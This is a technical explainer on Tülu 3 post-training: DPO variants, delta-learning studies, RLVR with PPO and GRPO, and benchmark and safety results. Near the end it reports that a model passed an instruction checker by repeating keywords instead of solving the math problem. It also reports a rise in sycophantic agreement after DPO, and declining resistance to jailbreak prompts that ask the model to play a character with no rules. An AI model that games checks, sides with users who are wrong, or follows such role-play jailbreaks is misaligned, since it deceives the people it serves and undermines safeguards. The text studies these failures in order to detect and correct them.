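$$L_{\text{norm}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left(\frac{\rho_c}{|y_c|} - \frac{\rho_r}{|y_r|}\right)\right)$$

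For example, a chosen response might have 400 tokens and a rejected one 100, with log-ratios of 8 and 4 partway through training. With $\beta$ = 0.1, ordinary DPO computes 0.1 × (8 − 4) = 0.4, which gives a loss of 0.513. This is below 0.693, so the model appears to have learned to prefer the chosen response.

Per token, however, the chosen response has gained only 8/400 = 0.02, while the rejected one has gained 4/100 = 0.04. Length-normalized DPO with $\beta$ = 5 computes 5 × (0.02 − 0.04) = −0.1, which gives a loss of 0.744. By this measure, the model has moved the wrong way. Ordinary DPO sums the gains over all tokens, so the chosen response had the larger total because it is longer. LLM judges tend to favour long responses, so ordinary DPO can make a model wordy.

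The reference model's probabilities never change, so Ai2 computed them once and stored them instead of keeping that second model in memory. Ai2 also processed the chosen and rejected responses one after the other, which further lowered peak memory use. These savings matter most for the 70B model.

### Comparing the algorithms

Ai2 compared four algorithms on UltraFeedback, starting from an early SFT checkpoint. SimPO resembles length-normalized DPO but doesn't use a reference model. PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, first trains a reward model on the preference pairs, then has the language model write new responses and reinforces those the reward model scores highly.

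| Method | Settings tried | Best average |
|---|---|---|
| SFT starting point | None | 55.7 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 6 | 57.3 |
| PPO | 2 | 55.5 |
| DPO | 1 | 55.2 |
| SimPO | 2 | 52.9 |

Only length-normalized DPO improved on the starting point, but Ai2 also gave it the most runs, and its results depended heavily on the settings. With three epochs and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, it averaged 46.8 when $\beta$ was 2, 53.4 when $\beta$ was 5, and 55.7 when $\beta$ was 15. Cutting the run with $\beta$ = 5 to one epoch raised its average to 57.3, the highest in the table. The one ordinary DPO run lasted three epochs and might also have scored higher with one. The table shows that Ai2 found a good setting for length-normalized DPO, but not that the algorithm is better.

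The case against PPO was based more on compute. A PPO run took about 28 hours on two eight-GPU machines, while a DPO run took about 4 hours on one, a fourteenfold difference in GPU-hours. Lambert and colleagues say that PPO was not fully tuned and reached scores comparable to DPO's.

| Final setting | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Length-normalized DPO | Length-normalized DPO |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
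| $\beta$ | 5 | 5 |
| Pairs per update | 128 | 128 |
| Epochs | 1 | 1 |
| Maximum length in tokens | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Updates in total, approximately | 2,120 | 2,610 |

The learning rates are a tenth of those for SFT. They rise over the first 10% of updates and then fall linearly.

Online DPO is one of two other methods that Ai2 left out of the recipe. The model writes new responses during training and a reward model sorts them into pairs, so the data reflect the model's current behavior. Ai2 tried it on mathematics, where it improved the GSM8K score little or not at all and lowered the MATH score. The team explored only a few settings, so this is weak evidence against the method in general.

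Rejection sampling improves SFT data by generating several responses to each prompt and keeping the best, but the gains were too small to justify the computation. It depended on a strong judge and worked much better when the original response was among the candidates.

### How good do the responses have to be?

Ai2's pipeline relies on strong models to write the responses and on GPT-4o to rank them. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) estimate that annotation alone cost about $10,000, or nearly 4 cents per prompt in the 8B mixture. To test whether the strong models or GPT-4o's rankings were necessary, they kept the 8B SFT checkpoint and the prompts but replaced all the responses. Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct wrote every chosen response and the 1.5B version wrote every rejected one, with no judge.

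| Preference data | MATH | GSM8K | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | 31.2 | 76.0 | 71.3 | 12.2 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 39.9 | 79.8 | 72.5 | 15.8 | 59.3 |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 42.6 | 83.4 | 78.6 | 36.1 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3 preference data | 42.6 | 84.2 | 80.4 | 32.8 | 63.0 |

The 3B model averages 57.5 on these benchmarks, about the same as the checkpoint its responses helped improve. On this average, which leaves out safety, the pairs labeled by model size did as well as Ai2's. GPT-4o preferred the larger model's response in 80.5% of the pairs, and training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave an average of 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 from labeling by size. Together with Ai2's comparison of judges, this suggests that the source of the labels matters little when the responses clearly differ in quality.

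Geng and colleagues' explanation is that the model learns from the difference, or delta, between the two responses. In one experiment, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct initially wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response. SFT on responses with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs with three headings in the chosen response and two in the rejected one raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word becoming a heading. The model followed the direction of the difference far beyond the number of headings in either response. This is useful when the chosen response is more accurate, but dangerous when the responses differ in style.

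They also trained on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models. Results improved as the gap in quality between chosen and rejected responses grew to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. The gap in Ai2's own data is larger than that, which may be why better chosen responses did not improve results here. Two pairings, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, made the model worse than the SFT checkpoint. In both, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses fell together during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that the model was learning to avoid rejected responses that were better than its own. Anyone running DPO can watch for this by logging the two probabilities separately, since the loss can keep decreasing while both fall.

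Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. In their experiments, better chosen responses consistently helped, while the quality of the rejected ones made little difference. They also derived the model that minimizes the DPO loss, assuming that chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently from distributions $\pi_c$ and $\pi_r$:

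$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y|x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_c(y|x)}{\pi_r(y|x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$$

A small example shows how far the two accounts agree. Suppose the SFT checkpoint answers a question correctly 80% of the time, the chosen responses are correct 70% of the time and the rejected ones 40%, and $\beta$ is 1. A correct answer gets a weight of (0.7/0.4) × 0.8 = 1.4 and a wrong one (0.3/0.6) × 0.2 = 0.1, so the trained model is correct 1.4/1.5 = 93% of the time. This improvement over the checkpoint and both sets of responses is an example of delta learning.

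If the checkpoint itself writes the rejected responses, they are correct 80% of the time. The weights become 0.7 and 0.3, and the model's accuracy drops to 70%, the same as that of the chosen responses. In this case the result depends entirely on the quality of the chosen responses, as Pan and colleagues argue. Geng and colleagues saw a smaller drop when they trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to prefer a 3B model's responses to its own, with its average score falling from 63.9 to 63.2. On-policy pairs therefore still need a reliable judge, even if pairs from a large and a small outside model do not.

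Delta learning has also been less reliable on other models. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) compares pairs made from single combinations of models with the OLMo 2 1B preference mixture, which draws on many models. On Qwen2 1.5B Instruct, five single combinations improved the average by 0.55 points, compared with 3.18 for the mixture. Pairs that prefer Qwen3 32B's responses to Qwen3 0.6B's improved it by only 0.17. The variety in a pool like Ai2's may therefore be worth the extra work, at least for small models that have already been through post-training.

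Ai2 used the same Qwen3 combination for part of Olmo 3's preference data. It had found that some strong responses no longer helped as SFT examples but became useful when paired with much worse ones. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the data comprise 125,000 of these delta pairs, 125,000 pairs ranked by a GPT judge, and 10,000 pairs from longer conversations. After DPO on the data, the 7B model's rate of sycophantic agreement (siding with a user who is wrong) more than doubled, and RLVR did not undo the increase. Training on the GPT-judged pairs alone produced less sycophantic agreement than training on the delta pairs alone. Pairing a large model with a small one removes the need for a judge, but the trained model also picks up any other habit that separates the large model from the small one.

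## Training on checkable answers and judging the finished models

DPO trains on a judge's comparisons between responses, and the judge may prefer a response that reads well even when its answer is wrong. RLVR, the last stage, replaces the judge with a program that checks the answer.

### Prompts and rewards

| Source of prompts | Number | What the program checks |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K training set | 7,473 | Whether the last number in the response is the right answer |
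| MATH training set | 7,500 | Whether the final answer matches the reference |
| Instructions with an added constraint | 14,973 | Whether the response meets the constraint |
| Total | 29,946 | |

The mathematics problems come from the benchmarks' training sets, so the model trains on the same type of question it is later tested on, though not on the test questions themselves. The constraints are also the same types as IFEval's.

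A response earns 10 if it passes the check and 0 if it fails. Correct working with a slip in the last line earns nothing, and a lucky guess earns the full 10. The model also pays a penalty for drifting from its starting point, the DPO checkpoint. Training maximizes the average of

$$v(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

over responses $y$ that the current model writes to each prompt $x$. Here $v(x,y)$ is the 10 or 0 from the program, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty.

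The optimizer, PPO, works in rounds. In each round, it compares the responses' rewards with predictions from the helper model, called the value model. If the value model predicts a reward of 6 and the response earns 10, PPO makes the response's tokens more probable. If another response to the same prompt earns 0, PPO makes its tokens less probable. PPO also limits how much the model being trained can change in one round, which reduces the damage from a batch that scored well by chance.

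Lambert and colleagues give the penalty coefficient $\beta$ for the 70B model as 0.07 in one place and 0.7 in another, a difference that greatly affects the reward. If a correct response of 400 tokens has a log-ratio of 20, an average of only 0.05 per token, it earns 10 − 1.4 = 8.6 with $\beta$ = 0.07 but 10 − 14 = −4 with $\beta$ = 0.7, which is less than a wrong answer with no drift would earn. The smaller value is more likely to be correct, since Ai2 tried values from 0.01 to 0.1 for the 8B model.

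A coefficient that is too small also causes problems. In Ai2's 8B runs, models with a weaker penalty drifted further and tended to have lower average scores. When Ai2 started from the SFT checkpoint instead of the DPO checkpoint, the model reached about the same reward on the training prompts but usually had lower test scores.

### What RLVR added

| Model | Benchmark | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
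| 8B | GSM8K | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| | MATH | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| | IFEval | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| 70B | GSM8K | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| | MATH | 62.3 | 63.0 |
| | IFEval | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| 405B | MATH | 59.9 | 67.3 |

All three targeted scores rose for the 8B model. It answered about 44 more of GSM8K's 1,319 questions correctly and passed about seven more of IFEval's 541 prompts, though the IFEval gain could easily be chance. The three gains total 6.3 points, which on their own would raise the twelve-benchmark average by 0.5. The average rose by about 0.4 because some other scores fell, safety most of all.

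The 70B model's average score barely changed. It already solved nearly all GSM8K problems, so it had little left to learn from them, but that doesn't explain the small gain on MATH. For a group on a budget, it is hard to justify 2,880 GPU-hours for this result.

The 405B run used only MATH problems. Ai2 found that this worked better for the largest model than a combination of GSM8K and IFEval data, and suggests that specialised data suits larger models better. The MATH score had not levelled off when the run ended.

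Ai2 concludes that RLVR improves math performance more in larger models. This may be true, but the comparison is weak because the 405B model trained on different prompts from the 70B model and began RLVR with a lower MATH score. Some of its gain may have only closed that gap.

Later work also raised doubts about what RLVR teaches. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* describes several papers that obtained most of the usual gains in mathematics by training on a single example, training without a checker, or sampling more responses from the base model. On this view, RLVR mostly brings out abilities that the base model already has. The random-reward result concerns Qwen, so it may not hold for Tülu 3, which uses Llama. A Tülu 3 run with random rewards would test this.

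### Tülu 3.1 and GRPO

For Tülu 3.1, Ai2 started again from the 8B DPO checkpoint. In place of a value model's prediction, GRPO has the model write several responses to the same prompt and compares each one with the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If three of four responses are correct, the rewards are 10, 10, 10 and 0, with a mean of 7.5 and a standard deviation of 4.33. Each correct response gets an advantage $A_i$ of 0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

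| Benchmark | Tülu 3 8B | Tülu 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 64.8 | 66.3 |
| GSM8K | 87.6 | 90.0 |
| MATH | 43.7 | 47.8 |
| IFEval | 82.4 | 83.9 |
| MMLU | 68.2 | 69.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 55.0 | 59.9 |
| Safety | 85.5 | 81.2 |

These scores come from the model card. Modular also lists some of them with a compressed copy of the model. The card's BigBenchHard scoring differs slightly from the paper's, which is why Tülu 3 averages 64.8 here and 65.1 elsewhere.

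The 1.5-point improvement is several times what the original RLVR stage added. But according to Ai2's *Llama 3.1 Tulu 3.1 8B*, the team also tuned the settings further, so the gain isn't all due to GRPO. PPO would quite possibly have done better with as much tuning.

### Comparison with other models

Newer models have since replaced every model in this comparison, so the scores reflect how the recipe performed at the time. The table gives selected results for the 70B model and competing models.

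| Benchmark | Tülu 3 70B | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all twelve | 76.2 | 74.1 | 72.8 | 69.6 |
| MMLU | 83.1 | 85.3 | 85.5 | 82.2 |
| PopQA | 46.5 | 46.4 | 30.6 | 39.0 |
| DROP | 74.3 | 77.0 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| GSM8K | 93.5 | 93.7 | 89.5 | 83.0 |
| HumanEval+ | 88.0 | 89.5 | 90.8 | 87.0 |
| IFEval | 83.2 | 88.0 | 87.6 | 83.5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 49.8 | 33.4 | 47.7 | 49.7 |
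| Safety | 88.3 | 76.5 | 87.0 | 84.9 |

Tülu 3 has the highest average, but the DROP benchmark accounts for nearly all of its 3.4-point lead over Qwen. Tülu 3 scores 40.1 points higher on DROP, which adds 3.3 points to its lead when divided across the 12 benchmarks. Without DROP, Tülu 3 averages 76.4 and Qwen 76.3.

Qwen's DROP score almost certainly reflects how it formats its answers more than how well it reads a passage. Lambert and colleagues attribute many of the low scores in their comparison to formatting, and the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B scores 54.4 on DROP. Following a test's expected format is a real skill, but a user who asks how many touchdowns a team scored won't mind getting the number in a full sentence.

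Tülu 3's 2.1-point average lead over Llama 3.1 70B Instruct comes from AlpacaEval 2 and safety. It scores 16.4 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 and 11.8 points higher on safety, which together add 2.35 points to its average across the twelve benchmarks. On the other ten, Llama averages 78.0 and Tülu 3 averages 77.7. Ai2's post-training therefore roughly matched Meta's on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding and following precise instructions, taken together, and beat it on chat and safety.

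The safety lead is more credible than the chat lead. AlpacaEval 2 uses a GPT-4 model to judge responses, and GPT-4o had picked the preferred responses in Tülu 3's preference data. Some of the 16.4 points may come from training Tülu 3 to write responses that OpenAI's models rate highly.

GPT-4o-mini also does poorly on DROP, but Tülu 3 would still lead it by almost four points on average without that benchmark. Ai2 took some of GPT-4o-mini's scores from other reports and estimated others, so its average is less reliable than the other models' averages.

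At the smaller size, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct averages 66.5 to Tülu 3 8B's 65.1. Qwen scores 69.9 on MATH and Tülu 3 scores 43.7, a gap that accounts for 2.2 points of the average, more than the 1.4 points separating the two models overall. Much of Qwen's advantage probably comes from its base model, which also did far better on MATH when Ai2 finetuned it on the Tülu 3 mixture.

Ai2 first reported an average of 57.8 for Qwen 2.5 7B, with 14.8 on MATH and 21.7 on BigBenchHard. Its later results put both scores at about 70, and Qwen moved from well behind Tülu 3 to slightly ahead. When comparing models from different developers, an implausibly low score is a good reason to look at the raw responses.

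Tülu 3 8B beats Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by 64.8 to 62.2 in the model card's scoring. It leads by 10.3 points on each of AlpacaEval 2 and safety, and together these account for 1.7 points of its 2.6-point overall lead.

Ai2 reports that the 405B model matches or outperforms GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, a large open-weight model from China. Its advantage over DeepSeek V3 is greater when the average score includes safety.

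### The unseen suite

On the benchmarks that Ai2 held back until the end, Llama 3.1 Instruct wins at both sizes.

| Unseen suite average | Tülu 3 | Llama 3.1 Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 34.2 | 36.4 |
| 70B | 47.2 | 51.3 |

Lambert and colleagues take the results on the unseen benchmarks as evidence that their recipe generalizes to new tests. They caution that other developers may have trained on these benchmarks, whereas Ai2 removed any dataset that overlapped with them.

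This caveat is fair but limited. Tülu 3 and Llama Instruct share a base model, so test questions in Meta's pretraining data could have helped both. Only questions in Meta's post-training data would favour Llama Instruct alone, and nobody outside Meta can check for those.

The choice of tests also plays a part, because the unseen suite has no safety benchmark and safety was one of Tülu 3's two big advantages at 70B. But Llama led by only 0.3 points on the ten development benchmarks other than AlpacaEval 2 and safety, compared with 4.1 points on the unseen suite. The most likely explanation for much of the remaining difference is that Ai2 had tuned its data to the development benchmarks. The recipe can still improve scores on new tests, even if it generalizes less well than Meta's.

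### Instructions outside IFEval

IFEval is the clearest case of such tuning. Adding persona-driven instructions to the SFT mixture greatly improved the IFEval score but left the IFEval-OOD score about the same, and RLVR then trained on IFEval's constraint types again.

In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) built IFBench, a harder test of the same skill. Several of them had worked on Tülu 3. IFBench has 300 prompts and 58 new constraints, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. The prompts come from previously unreleased WildChat conversations, and people checked that each constraint made sense for its prompt.

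| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 72.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 |
| After DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| After RLVR (final model) | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 |
| DPO checkpoint with new RLVR run | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| The same, with a reward model added | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The final model meets most of IFEval's constraints but fewer than a third of IFBench's. Pyatkin and colleagues attribute such gaps to overfitting and found them in most models they tested. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also scored below 50% on IFBench. Some of the gap must come from difficulty, though, because they chose the constraints to be challenging. Tülu 3's IFBench score also rose at every training stage, so the model learned more than how to meet IFEval's 25 constraints.

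The new RLVR run started from Ai2's DPO checkpoint and used GRPO. It added 29 training constraints, widened the ranges for values such as word limits, and put several constraints in one prompt. None of the 29 appears in IFBench, yet the trained model scored 19.1 points higher on it than the checkpoint did. Training on a wider variety of constraints evidently helps a model follow new ones.

They also compared GRPO with DPO on the same prompts. For DPO, they collected responses from five models and paired those that met every constraint with those that broke at least one. Starting from the DPO checkpoint, GRPO reached 89.7 on IFEval and further DPO reached 79.7. On IFBench, GRPO reached 30.6 and DPO 29.3. Most of GRPO's advantage was on familiar kinds of constraints.

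### Passing the check without answering

The new RLVR run lowered the model's AlpacaEval 2 score by 12.2 points. In an extreme example of what can go wrong, the task in one prompt is to work out how much a flower shop should cut its price to earn the most. The shop sells 20 pots a day at a profit of 40 yuan each and would sell 25 more for every yuan off the price. The response must also have at least 972 words, at least six highlighted sections, five uses of "interview" and a few other keywords.

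With a price cut of *p* yuan, the daily profit is (40 − *p*)(20 + 25*p*), which peaks at 10,404 yuan when *p* = 19.6. The printed response repeats the required keywords in bold many times and contains none of this solution. The program tests only the constraints, so a page of keywords can score as high as a solution that meets the same constraints.

A judge can detect this problem even when the checker can't. When Pyatkin and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate how well responses dealt with the main request, ignoring the constraint, it gave higher ratings to the model from before the new RLVR run. This suggests a simple way to detect the problem during training. If the pass rate rises while a judge's ratings of the same responses fall, the model is probably learning to satisfy the checker while handling the user's main request less well.

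To fix this, they brought back Ai2's 8B reward model. A response that passes the check gains 1 point if the reward model scores it above 7 and loses 0.5 if not. This recovered most of the AlpacaEval 2 loss, but the IFBench score fell to 30, only 4.5 points above the DPO checkpoint. They call the resulting decline slight, which is hard to agree with for IFBench. Lambert and colleagues had tried adding reward-model scores to the program's reward in the original RLVR stage, but got better results without them.

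### Safety after each stage

The 8B model's safety score was highest after SFT, at 93.1, then fell to 87.2 after DPO and 85.5 after RLVR. The drop was uneven across the six tests.

| Safety test | After SFT | Final 8B model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do-Anything-Now | 88.3 | 62.0 | −26.3 |
| JailbreakTrigger | 95.8 | 85.5 | −10.3 |
| WildJailbreakTest | 86.7 | 78.8 | −7.9 |
| HarmBench | 98.4 | 94.7 | −3.7 |
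| WildGuardTest | 99.2 | 98.5 | −0.7 |
| XSTest | 90.4 | 93.3 | +2.9 |

The three largest drops are all on jailbreak tests, which disguise harmful requests to get past a model's refusals. More than half of the total decline comes from one of these tests, Do-Anything-Now, which uses prompts that people shared online. Many of these prompts tell the model to play a character with no rules. The model still refuses most plainly harmful requests, and its score improved on XSTest, which also counts needless refusals of harmless questions.

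A plausible cause is that neither later stage directly rewards refusal. GPT-4o did not rate the preference data for harm, and the RLVR prompts cover only mathematics and following constraints. A jailbreak is also an instruction, so a model that becomes better at following instructions may become easier to trick.

Even after these losses, Tülu 3 8B scores about ten points higher on this safety average than Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (75.2) and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct (75.0). But the final model fails 38% of the Do-Anything-Now prompts, a weakness the average doesn't show. A team that adapts the recipe should run the jailbreak tests separately after each stage, and could add jailbreak prompts to the preference data with refusals as the chosen responses.
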